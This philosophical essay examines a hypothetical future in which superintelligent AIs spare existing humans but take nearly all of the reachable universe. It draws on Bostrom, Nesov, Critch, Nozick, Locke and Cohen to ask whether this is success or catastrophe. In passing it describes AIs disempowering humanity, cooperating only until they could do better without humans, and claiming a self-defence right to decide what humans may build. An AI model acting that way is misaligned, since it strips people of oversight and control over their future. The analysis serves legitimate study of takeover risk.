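# If Superintelligences Respected Human Rights but Took the Rest of the Universe

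## The scenario and the ideas behind it

The spared-Earth outcome is a hypothetical future in which superintelligent AIs respect the rights of everyone already alive, but use almost all of the universe beyond Earth for goals that humans do not share. It falls between the two futures people most often imagine for very advanced AI, in which machines either destroy humanity or serve it. Nobody loses anything they now have, but humans never get the stars and galaxies that they or their descendants might have reached. People who think about the long-term future disagree about how bad that is.

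In one version of the scenario, AIs far more capable than any human come to run their own affairs. They kill nobody, and they leave people their houses, farms, savings and countries. The sun shines on Earth as before. Meanwhile the AIs launch a few small craft that settle around other stars, build copies of themselves from the material there and send the copies onward. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described the result of such a process as a sphere of infrastructure, centred on the home planet, that grows at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. Inside the sphere, the AIs turn matter into machinery for whatever they want, which might be only to calculate more decimal places of pi. Humans end up with a minute part of the *cosmic endowment*, which is all the matter and energy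 that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

The closest published description of this scenario is Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). Nesov thinks it likely that humans will live well on a sliver of the available resources while AIs take the rest. A mature superintelligence, Nesov argues, would have no use for humans, so, unlike a factory farmer, it would have no reason to mistreat them in the course of getting something from them. Keeping them alive and comfortable would take very little of its resources, so even slight concern for their welfare would be enough. Nesov compares this to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which humans probably would not want to let die out if they could save it safely and with few resources.

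But a slight concern can lose out to a stronger one. A commenter on the essay called the balance fragile, because humans would die out if the AIs valued them a little less, and the AIs would share real power if they valued humans a little more. The spared-Earth outcome has a firmer basis because its AIs treat human rights as a *side constraint*, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a limit on what an agent may do in pursuing any goal, rather than as another goal to weigh against the rest.

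### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, including scientific invention, judgement and dealing with people. A chess computer does not qualify, because it is good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify either, because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect.

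The *orthogonality thesis* implies that a superintelligence would not necessarily be wise about what is worth wanting. As Bostrom states it, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, a final goal being something an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples are AIs whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate pi, or to maximize the number of paperclips. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

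Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them will be moved to act on them. If they are right, a superintelligence might reason its way to decent goals. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even then. An agent might plan superbly but lack some other faculty needed to grasp moral facts, or it might have other desires strong enough to override its moral motivation. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging his life around this indifference.

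The thesis is about which goals AIs could have, not how likely real AIs are to have them, although Bostrom suspects that simple goals such as calculating pi would be easier to build in than humanlike ones. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as idealised agents too impractical to build and as physically possible ones.

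Very different final goals can lead to similar behaviour, which explains why the AIs in the scenario spread so far. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. Bostrom points out that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest distant galaxies, since it could use them to build defences for the planet and computers for better planning. Starting the expansion would take few resources, because one successful self-copying probe would be enough. By the same logic, an AI with no constraint on its conduct would have a reason to use up Earth, including human bodies, which are also made of usable matter.

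### Agreement on a few rules

*Thin moral convergence* is agreement among very different reasoners on a few moral rules, without agreement on what is worth bringing about. Andrew Critch argues for something like it in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). The argument starts from a familiar puzzle in which two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow but have not arranged a place, and each knows that the other is in the same position. Most people would go to the Eiffel Tower, because it is the place each expects the other to expect. Such focal points are also called Schelling points, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied them.

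Critch then imagines asking the members of every successful civilisation in the cosmos whether stealing is good or bad. They cannot confer, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Anything that makes plans and holds resources needs some stability to function, and theft disrupts it, which is a reason to answer "bad". It is hard to argue for "good", because a society in which everyone has to guard everything against everyone else puts a great deal of effort into doing so. Any intelligent respondent can see that "bad" is easier to argue for, can expect others to see this too, and so answers "bad". Critch thinks the same reasoning shows that killing and lying are bad and that mutually beneficial trade is good. It gives much less guidance on questions that depend on human biology, such as sexual morality.

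This limited convergence fits the scenario, since Critch expects other civilisations to recognise that theft and killing are bad but still often use resources in ways that go against human preferences. The spared-Earth outcome also assumes that the AIs follow these rules and treat them as limits, but Critch's argument establishes neither. Critch acknowledges that a civilisation could recognise the common rule against robbing outsiders and carry on robbing them. The rules also hold only other things being equal, so theft counts as a "con" that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

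An earlier essay, Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023), suggests that many civilisations might share a norm of respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side, so aliens should get some form of consent before visiting Earth. A reviewer of the essay noted that a paperclip-maximiser that followed such norms would be "nice" to humans to some degree. The reviewer thought this possible but far from clear, and Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not discover and obey the norms automatically. Still, "norm-following paperclip-maximiser" fairly describes the agents in the spared-Earth outcome.

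Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, arrives at a similar picture by a different argument. He suggests that advanced civilisations, superintelligences or other powerful beings may share norms at a cosmic scale, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions, and that these norms might let each member spend a portion of its resources on its own "idiosyncratic purposes". The proposal rests on several assumptions, which *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) lays out as a ladder, each depending on those below: that rationality is a useful basis for thinking about such beings, that some of them can coordinate at scale, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos at large, that some of these preferences give others a reason to comply, and that a superintelligence could discover them. Shared norms would not necessarily favour the weak. In an earlier draft, *Base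 Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) grants that powerful actors have more say in forming norms, and he offers only possible ways in which the powerless might still be protected.

A much stronger kind of convergence would make the scenario impossible. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research group Forethought, considers whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and would want to act on it. If AIs did this along with humans, their goals would not stay alien. Forethought argues that convergence on this scale is unlikely even among humans. People now agree about health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology supplies them in plenty, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and they may value very different things.

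*Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, by Wei Dai, helps to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. It lists possibilities about the nature of morality, ranging from a universe where most intelligent beings share similar preferences, because there are facts about what to prefer, to one with no normative facts at all, not even about rationality. The possibilities in between include worlds where beings share some moral values but also have idiosyncratic ones, and worlds where each person's values depend on their own psychology. The list covers only what one should value, and Wei Dai expressly leaves out morality in the sense of cooperation and compromise. Thin moral convergence concerns morality in that sense, so it could hold in most of these worlds, whereas alien goals would be rare only in the first.

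### How shared rules can sit with unshared goals

Orthogonality and thin moral convergence are compatible, even though one stresses how much minds can differ and the other how much they agree. Let *A* be the set of plans available to an AI, and let *U*(*a*) be how well plan *a* achieves its final goal. An AI without constraints picks the plan in *A* with the highest *U*. An AI with a side constraint first excludes *R*, the set of plans that violate somebody's rights, and then picks the plan with the highest *U* from those that remain. The constraint limits the means the AI may use but doesn't change *U*, which could equally measure digits of pi calculated or human happiness.

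By contrast, an AI that merely dislikes violating rights would maximise something like *U*(*a*) − *w* × *V*(*a*), where *V* counts the violations in a plan and *w* is the weight the AI gives to each. For any fixed *w*, a large enough gain in *U* would outweigh a violation, and an AI that could acquire whole galaxies may find very large gains.

The orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence without the constraint against violating rights is possible, while the convergence claim is that few or none will in fact lack it. These claims are consistent even if convergence on the constraint counts as convergence on part of a goal. It may count, depending on how broadly one uses the word "goal", because an AI that rejects rights-violating plans could be said to care about rights in some sense.

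### What the scenario fixes and what it leaves open

The spared-Earth outcome assumes that the lives, bodies and present holdings of existing people are safe and will stay safe. Lasting safety is a separate assumption because, as Bostrom warns, an AI that cooperates only to serve its own goals would turn on humans as soon as it expected to do better without them. The AIs in the scenario would continue to respect human rights even then.

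In the scenario, *unclaimed resources*, meaning matter and energy that no existing person owns or uses, are open to whoever reaches them. Whether the AIs are entitled to take them is left open. A long tradition in political philosophy limits the taking of unowned things by the *Lockean proviso*, named after John Locke, which requires the taker to leave enough and as good for others, or at least to leave them no worse off.

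The AIs also have *alien goals*, final aims that humans do not share and would not come to share on reflection. AIs that learned from human writing might have strange goals that humans would one day endorse. The scenario excludes such AIs, which Nesov counts as part of the future of humanity.

Other details are open, including how much humans keep, and each can change how the outcome looks. Even leaving humans Earth doesn't settle who gets the sunlight, since nobody owns the sun. A commenter on Nesov's essay suggested that AIs might enclose the sun in solar collectors and leave Earth in the dark. People use the light that reaches Earth, so the AIs must let it through, but the far larger part that misses Earth is unclaimed. In more generous versions, humans keep the solar system or a whole galaxy. Forethought describes a division in which one group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia,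 while another, which wants to maximise total wellbeing, takes every other accessible galaxy. Each group gets nearly the best future it can imagine. This is an example of *moral trade*, in which parties with different values each get more of what they value. In the spared-Earth outcome, the AIs need not have bargained with anyone. The size of the human share would also matter more over time. Nesov notes that a small allotment of matter limits how far human minds can grow and how long a civilisation can last once the stars have burned out.

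The scenario also leaves open whether people born later have the same protection. If rights belong only to those alive when the AIs take over, Earth might become unclaimed when the last of them dies, unless their heirs inherit their claims along with their land. The discussion under Nesov's essay includes the opposite case, in which a superintelligence lets the living die to save resources and later restores humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve a human future but violate the rights of every existing person, so it falls outside the scenario.

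The AIs could use the rest of the universe in very different ways. A galaxy full of machinery for calculating pi may contain nothing that anyone could care about, but alien goals could also involve minds with lives of their own. *Moral extension risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a possible superintelligence that does not slaughter humans but sees little reason to devote many resources to them when it could use those resources for beings it considers more valuable. It might be right about those beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They expect that most possible minds would not value a diversity of perspectives, and that a resource-hungry AI of that sort would prevent any other civilisation from existing in its region of the universe.

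### Three verdicts

The outcome could be a success, since the AIs wrong nobody and the people they spare may do extremely well. Bostrom once remarked, about sharing the benefits of a friendly superintelligence, that even a tiny share could guarantee "a very long and very good life". Calling the outcome a success is easy to justify on a *person-affecting view*, which holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person.

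The outcome could instead be a *permanent disempowerment*, a lasting state in which humans survive but have no significant say over the wider future. Leonard Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* uses the phrase more broadly, to include extinction, but here it refers only to people who are alive and may be comfortable.

Or it could be an astronomical loss, because humans would never create nearly everything they might have made of the cosmic endowment. The size of that loss depends heavily on how value grows with resources. On a *linear view*, twice the resources, used equally well, bring twice the value. On a *bounded view*, value approaches a ceiling as good things are added, and a single flourishing planet might already be close to it. Those who accept the linear view may call the outcome an *existential catastrophe*, an event that ends humanity or destroys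 most of the value or potential of its future, though definitions differ.

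## What rights as side constraints forbid and what they leave open

The spared-Earth outcome looks like a success partly because the AIs seem to wrong nobody. Whether they do depends on what rights people have. On most accounts, rights protect people's bodies and belongings, so they would protect everyone on Earth. Accounts differ on whether anyone has a claim to things that nobody yet owns, such as other stars. Nozick discusses both issues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that does little more than protect its citizens from force, theft and fraud.

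### Constraints and goals

One way to take rights seriously is to keep total violations as low as possible, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Someone who treats rights as side constraints instead refuses to violate them at all, even to prevent other violations. The two views usually recommend the same conduct, but they differ in Nozick's example of a mob, enraged by a crime, that is killing people and burning part of a town. Punishing a person known to be innocent would calm the mob and so minimise violations, but a side constraint forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a starker case, in which A can stop W from murdering three people only by killing B, who has done nothing wrong. On Nozick's view, A must not kill B.

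Because humans rob, assault and kill one another every day, an AI that wanted only to minimise rights violations might put everyone under surveillance, lock up likely offenders or sedate the whole population, provided that it committed fewer violations than it prevented. Side constraints rule out these measures, but they don't oblige the AI to help anyone, because the rights in Nozick's theory are negative, meaning that they only forbid others from doing certain things to a person. An AI could let a plague spread or an asteroid fall without violating anyone's rights, as long as it hadn't caused the danger. To give humans the comfortable lives that Nesov imagines, it would need some further motive, such as a slight concern for their welfare.

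Nozick prefers constraints because people live separate lives. Someone may sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, since the same person benefits. But when a society sacrifices one member for the rest, the victim gets nothing back, and there is no larger being whose life goes better on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't rule out utilitarian reasoning, because a utilitarian can think it rational to reduce costs wherever they fall without believing in any such being. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson objects that Nozick slides from the claim that rights constrain us to some extent to the claim that they constrain us entirely. Nozick leaves open whether rights might give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror", but the scenario has to assume that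 they never do.

It also has to assume that the AIs may not override a right by paying compensation. Nozick at one point considers letting people cross one another's boundaries without consent if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. In law, a right that others may override in this way is protected by a *liability rule*, and a right whose owner can refuse any price is protected by a *property rule*. If only liability rules protected people, the AIs could dismantle a city and move its inhabitants to a better one. They still could not kill anyone, because the dead cannot be compensated. According to the Stanford entry, allowing boundary crossings with compensation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Nozick returns to the stronger conception, which requires consent, when he discusses property. People in the spared-Earth outcome need that conception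 too, because otherwise the AIs could take Earth once they had something better to give them in exchange.

### Things that nobody owns

A star has no rights, and an AI could take apart an unowned one without touching anyone's body or belongings. Everyone is permitted to use such a star, but nobody has a claim that others leave it alone. Side constraints on how an AI treats people therefore rule out very few plans for using it.

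But taking the star does affect other people. Nozick observes that once one party owns a thing, everyone else loses the liberty to use it. They would also lose that liberty if an AI burned a star for energy without claiming to own it. Any theory of property therefore needs a principle for when one party may take this liberty from everyone else.

The classic principle comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke assumes that God gave the world to mankind in common, but that each person owns their own body and labour. Someone who gathers acorns or kills a deer mixes their labour with something held in common and thereby makes it theirs, without needing anyone's permission. Locke remarks that people would have starved if they had needed the consent of all mankind before eating.

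It is unclear how much someone comes to own through this labour. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asks why mixing what I own with what I don't own isn't a way of losing what I own. If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, I probably don't come to own the sea. A self-copying probe that lands in a new galaxy has at first worked on only a few rocks. On a narrow reading of Locke, the AIs would own only those rocks and would gain the rest piece by piece as they put it to use, which would slow their claims but not stop them.

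In Locke's theory, ownership also depends on whom the labourer works for. Locke counts the turf his servant has cut as his own property. If AIs were servants in this sense, the stars they mined would belong to the humans they served. But the AIs in the spared-Earth outcome run their own affairs, so they would have to count as owners themselves. They might, because the features Nozick suggests as a basis for rights include rationality, moral agency and the ability to guide one's life by an overall plan, none of which obviously requires a human body.

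One of Locke's two limits on taking is that people may take only what they can use before it spoils. This limit favours the AIs, which would use every star, over humans who wanted to keep a few galaxies as wilderness. However, Locke also defends enclosure by arguing that it benefits everybody. He reasons that someone who gets as much from ten enclosed acres as from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. Machinery for calculating pi gives mankind nothing, so the AIs could not use this defence unless they shared some of what they produced.

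### Enough and as good

Locke's other limit is the "enough, and as good" proviso. He compares taking land to drinking from a river, where nobody can complain that another man took a long drink if a whole river of the same water is left.

The AIs could take one star from the Milky Way and leave hundreds of billions, but taking the last one would leave nothing for anyone else. Nozick describes an argument that if the last taking is wrong, all the earlier ones are too. Suppose that Z is the first person to find nothing left to take. Y, who took the last piece, made Z worse off and so had no right to it. But then X, who took the piece before, ended everyone's permissible taking and made Y worse off, so X had no right to take it either. The same reasoning applies to everyone back to A, the first person to take anything. If the argument is sound, nobody can permanently own any part of a finite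 universe.

Nozick avoids this result by distinguishing two ways in which taking a thing can make others worse off. They may lose the chance to improve their situation by acquiring it, or they may lose the use of something they previously used freely. A stringent proviso would forbid takings that cause either loss, while a weaker one would forbid only those that cause the second. Nozick adopts a condition close to the weaker one. Under either proviso, a taking that would otherwise be forbidden is permissible if the taker compensates the losers.

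On this reading, the AIs could take nearly everything. People on Earth make little use of other stars except to look at and study them. If the AIs enclosed the stars, the night sky would gradually go dark, and they would owe people compensation for that. A cure for a common disease would be far more than enough. The general test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, is roughly whether each person is at least as well off as they would have been had all natural things stayed in common. This is a low bar, since people would be very poor if no one owned anything. If the AIs fell short of it, they would owe compensation but would not have to return anything.

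The proviso is more useful to humans in two special cases. In one of Nozick's examples, someone finds a new substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease and takes the whole supply. At first he harms nobody, because nobody else would have found it. But the likelihood that somebody would have found it grows with time, and Nozick suggests that this might limit the finder's rights, such as his right to bequeath the substance. He defends time limits on patents in a similar way. If humans would have reached a certain star in ten thousand years without the AIs, the AIs' exclusive right to it might lapse after about that long. Applying this to the cosmos raises two difficulties. A patented invention still exists when its patent expires, but the AIs may have used up the star by then, in which case they would have to compensate humans for it instead. And humans would lose nothing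 if the AIs took the most distant galaxies they could reach by setting out early, because those galaxies would have slipped out of range before slower human ships arrived.

The other case is an emergency. Nozick holds that someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the other holes dried up later through no fault of his. Nor may the owner of the only island in an area order a castaway off it. The proviso applies to a holding for as long as anyone owns it. So if Earth became uninhabitable, perhaps because the ageing Sun had grown too hot, AIs that owned every other planet could not turn the refugees away, though humans could claim only what they needed to survive.

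Other theorists have set the requirement higher or lower. Mack (2026), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, refers readers to a more demanding proviso by Fabian Wendt, who thinks that everyone must have enough to pursue their own projects. A prosperous Earth would probably satisfy it. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism*, the economist Israel Kirzner argues that whoever discovers a resource in effect creates it and so is entitled to it. On his view, the AIs would owe nothing for the stars they found, though it is not clear what discovery would mean here, since human astronomers have already catalogued many of them.

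### Cohen's objection to the baseline

The weaker proviso is so permissive because Nozick compares the outcome with only one alternative, in which the thing stays unowned. G. A. Cohen attacks this choice in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986) with an example, given here with made-up numbers. Ann and Ben live off a common field, and each gathers ten baskets of food a day. Ann encloses the field and organises the work so well that it yields thirty baskets. She pays Ben eleven and keeps nineteen. Ben is better off than before, so Nozick has to allow the enclosure. But Ben might have organised the work just as well, and if he had enclosed the field first, he would have the nineteen. Or they might have owned it together and taken fifteen each. Nozick's test leaves out these possibilities, so it lets whoever encloses the field first keep most of the gain.

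In a race to settle space, the AIs would move first because they are faster. They could truthfully say that humans are no worse off than if the universe had stayed untouched. Cohen would reply that humans might have settled it themselves or jointly with the AIs, and that nothing makes the untouched universe the right comparison. Another possible comparison is a history in which nobody built the AIs. If humans would eventually have spread through the galaxy in that history, the takeover has deprived humanity of most of what it would have had, though not necessarily anyone now alive.

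Cohen also questions whether the world was ever unowned. His essay opens with a passage in which Rousseau imagines someone pulling up the stakes around the first enclosed plot and reminding people that the fruits of the earth belong to everyone. If people jointly own the world from the start, nobody may use any of it without the others' agreement. Humans could then refuse to let the AIs leave the solar system until the AIs agreed to give them a generous share.

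Under joint ownership, each owner can veto any use of anything, so one stubborn person could stop all the others from mining an asteroid or even picking an apple. Locke's remark about starvation anticipates this problem. Cohen accepts that people in such a world would own themselves only in a formal sense, because they could do almost nothing without permission. He uses this to argue that self-ownership is worth little without rights over the world outside, as is also the case for a landless worker who has to accept whatever terms the owners offer. In the essay's continuation, *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality: Part II*, he identifies self-ownership as the foundation of Nozick's philosophy. Someone could accept self-ownership and still reject all the conclusions Nozick draws from it about who may take the stars.

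### Equal claims to natural resources

Vallentyne (2006) explains in *Libertarianism* that left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people fully own themselves, but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. A person who claims a resource may have to pay the others for its value. *Are Chamberlain and Gretzky entitled to their earnings?* (2014) likewise treats an egalitarian proviso as a way to achieve equality without giving up self-ownership. This view is compatible with side constraints because it does not require anyone to sacrifice their body or labour for others.

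Hillel Steiner's version is the simplest. Each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of all natural resources, and after that people may trade as they like. Mises Wire notes that this kind of equal division leads to a form of libertarianism, not socialism. Suppose there are *H* humans and *M* AIs with the standing of persons. The humans' combined share is *H*/(*H* + *M*), which is everything if no AIs count as persons, and nearly everything if there are eight billion humans and a thousand AIs. But AIs can copy themselves, and with a thousand AIs for every human the share would fall to about a tenth of one percent, which would still be worth far more than Earth. The humans' share would shrink to the value of a single average star only if the number of AIs per human were about equal to the number of stars within reach.

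AIs that wanted more of the universe might make copies to get it. A sensible version of the rule would require anyone who creates new claimants to provide for them from their own share. This would also apply to humans who had very large families.

Michael Otsuka proposes a different kind of equality in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003). On his view, people may take unowned things as long as they leave others able to acquire an equally good share, and shares are equally good when they enable people to live equally well. How this applies to the AIs depends on whether they have lives that can go well or badly. If they don't, their share would have no welfare to support, and humans would have by far the stronger claim. If they do, and each of them can turn a galaxy into millions of years of bliss, humans would need enough to live comparably well. That might take far more than Earth if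 extra resources could make human lives much longer and richer, but little more if there is a limit to how good a human life can be. Otsuka's principle is therefore less certain than Steiner's to give humans a large share.

On the version that requires payment, the AIs could take whichever galaxies they wanted but would owe humans for them. Vallentyne's *Left-Libertarianism* (2012) contrasts such egalitarian limits with right-libertarianism, which sets very weak limits on taking or none at all. If several AIs competed for the same galaxies, the price would be high, and humans would receive an enormous income without settling any galaxies themselves. They might still have no territory beyond Earth unless they chose to spend the income on it.

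Left-libertarians need to explain why eight billion people on one planet have any claim to galaxies that none of them has visited. Nozick argues similarly that anyone who believes a group collectively owns the land where it lives must show why the group has rights over that land that outsiders lack. If left-libertarians answer that everybody has an equal claim to everything natural, any alien civilisations would have a claim too, and the human share would shrink again. But the AIs would also have to justify their claim, because getting to a galaxy first is not obviously a better reason for owning all of it than being one of many who could use it.

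### Sunlight, risk and self-defence

Some things the AIs might do are hard to classify as respecting or violating rights. Collectors around the Sun would not touch anyone's body or property, so a ban on aggression alone might not protect Earth's sunlight. Nozick's weaker proviso would protect it, much as it protects travellers who need the water hole. But the proviso would let the AIs block the Sun if they supplied equally good artificial light and heat. If people have a property right in the light that falls on their land, the AIs would need their consent even to make that substitution.

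Risk is a harder problem. Almost anything an AI does near Earth carries some chance of killing someone, so a side constraint that excluded every plan with any such chance would leave hardly any plans. But a constraint that tolerates small risks can permit a very large total risk. If each engineering project near the Sun had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying Earth, a billion independent projects would together have about a 63% chance of doing so. The AIs would have to limit the combined risk of everything they did, and somebody would have to decide what limit was acceptable.

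Compensation solves only part of this. One reason Nozick gives for not allowing every harm that the culprit pays for afterwards is fear. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you afterwards, you would worry about it even if it never happened, and nobody would compensate you for the worry. People living beside vast machines that they could neither understand nor switch off might feel the same way. The AIs could pay them in advance for small dangers, but they could not pay anyone after Earth had been destroyed. The case for requiring consent is therefore strongest for that risk, although it is hard to see how the AIs would get consent from eight billion people.

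The AIs' right of self-defence could also leave humans with much less freedom. Nozick's ban on aggression allows force against someone who poses a threat, even an innocent one. He imagines a villain throwing someone down a well onto a man at the bottom. The falling person has done nothing wrong but will crush the man below. Humans building a new superintelligence might likewise be an innocent threat to the existing AIs, if it was likely to attack them. The AIs could then claim a right to stop the work. Nozick also holds that those who prohibit a risky activity to protect themselves must compensate the people the prohibition disadvantages. AIs could follow this principle scrupulously and still decide forever what humans may build. The self-defence argument would not allow them to ban human starships merely because the ships might reach a star first.

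### People not yet born

The AIs would use what they took for billions of years, and nearly all the humans who lived during that time would be born after the taking. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that such people can have rights against those who act before their birth. He thought that having rights requires having interests, and that we can be confident future people will have interests even if we don't know who those people will be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. That person has harmed the child, even though the child did not exist when they left the glass. AIs that slowly poisoned Earth would wrong its future inhabitants in the same way.

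But on Feinberg's view these rights depend on the people coming into existence, and nobody has a right to be born. If everyone now alive freely chose not to have children, the end of humanity would be a tragedy, but it would not violate anyone's rights. AIs that respected human rights could not sterilise people to bring this about, because that would violate the rights of the living. They could, however, prevent an immense number of people from ever living around other stars, and those people would have no complaint because they would never exist. Whether the outcome is worse without them is a question about value, and person-affecting views and their rivals disagree about the answer.

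People who will in fact live on Earth after the takeover face a different obstacle, which Parfit named the *non-identity problem*. Who gets born depends on which people have children together and exactly when they conceive, so after a century or two, any large change in society will have produced an entirely different set of people from those who would otherwise have existed. Parfit describes a community that chooses to use up its resources instead of conserving them. People enjoy a higher standard of living for a few generations, and then it falls far below what conservation would have made possible. The people who live in these poorer times would never have existed if the community had conserved, so the choice has not made them worse off as long as their lives are worth living.

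A woman born on Earth three hundred years after the AIs take the stars cannot say that she would have been better off if they had left the stars alone, because then somebody else would have been born instead. Under the Lockean proviso, as Nozick uses it, the test is whether taking a thing has worsened a person's situation. Read literally, the proviso gives her no grounds to complain about the original taking, however bad her situation is.

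Nozick himself rejects a very similar argument. He imagines a couple who want to have a child only so that they can kill it at age three, and who defend the plan by saying that three years of life are better than none. He answers that once a person exists, they have claims even against those who created them in order to violate those claims. So the AIs could not justify killing the woman by telling her that she owes her existence to the takeover. But this doesn't repair the proviso, which depends on a comparison that she cannot make.

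An equal claim to natural resources does not depend on such a comparison. If every person is entitled to a share, so is she, whatever led to her birth. Parfit doubted that rights could fully solve the non-identity problem, since someone who is glad to be alive might waive a right that could not have been fulfilled without preventing their birth. Here, though, the AIs could give her a share when she is born, if they have kept enough in reserve. To know how much to reserve, they would have to know how many people will ever live, which depends partly on how much they reserve. Dividing the resources once, among the people alive at the takeover, avoids this circularity but gives her only what she inherits.

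### The Outer Space Treaty

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or by any other means. States therefore cannot make them national property by working on them, as Locke thought people could do with common things. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space and to enter every area of celestial bodies.

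The Outer Space Treaty binds states, and a superintelligence that answered to no state would not be a party to it. AIs might still accept a similar rule, which would forbid them to own the stars but would not clearly forbid them to use the stars up. Governments already disagree about this question on a smaller scale. A 2015 United States law lets American citizens own material they extract from asteroids, on the theory that taking material from a place is not the same as claiming the place. By that reasoning, an AI could take a whole planet apart without appropriating it. The treaty's guarantee of free access to celestial bodies supports the opposite view, because taking a planet apart would prevent anyone else from visiting it.

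The treaty would not give humans a share in either case. A ban on ownership leaves everyone equally free to use the stars, but that freedom is worth little to someone who reaches them a million years after someone else.

### Rights that would secure a share

Only a right to natural resources as such would secure a large part of the cosmos for humans; rights over their bodies, labour and belongings would not be enough. Steiner's equal shares would give humans a large part, and joint ownership would give them a veto they could use to bargain for one. Under Nozick's proviso, they could expect little more than refuge in an emergency and payment for what they had lost.

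A rule against stealing applies only once it is settled what belongs to whom, so AIs could never steal and still reject any equal claim to the stars. Critch's argument that very different civilisations would recognise theft as bad does not settle whether taking an unclaimed galaxy is theft. If humans have an equal claim to natural resources, AIs that took almost everything and paid nothing would violate human rights on an enormous scale, even if they never harmed anyone on Earth. To respect those rights, they would have to leave humans many more stars or pay for the ones they took.

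## How much humans would keep and how much would go elsewhere

### The galaxies within reach

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a ship leaving Earth today could never reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see, even at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates that the farthest reachable galaxies are now 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, together containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

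An older, often quoted figure of about 4 billion galaxies comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how far self-copying probes could travel. Probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, compared with 760 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%.

The two estimates differ partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, which gives them less than half as many in a given volume as Ord. Their probes also coast after launch, and the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. Ord assumes ships that keep up their speed, either by thrusting continuously or by breaking the journey into shorter trips. At half the speed of light, such ships could reach an eighth of his 20 billion galaxies, or about 2.5 billion, which is more than twenty times Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for the same launch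 speed.

Estimates of the number of stars vary even more. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, gives roughly 10²² accessible star systems, in the middle of Ord's range. Bostrom's 2014 figure was 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. But one planet's share is tiny on any of these estimates.

About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach, which Ord points out is only one part in 5 billion. Waiting a million years would mean losing about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain reachable. AIs that spent a century negotiating with humans before setting out would lose some 300 galaxies out of 20 billion.

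### From stars to lives

Bostrom has twice estimated how many lives these resources could support. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered only the supercluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. He calculated that about 10¹⁴ potential biological human lives are lost for every second of delay in settling it, or 10²⁹ if people can exist as computer simulations. He used these figures to argue that reaching the stars safely matters far more than reaching them soon.

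According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates that everything within reach could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, or 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. That is 10²⁷ operations per life, enough to run a brain for a century at about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. For biological humans, his total is only about 10³⁵ lives. The larger figure depends on whether a computer can support a human mind.

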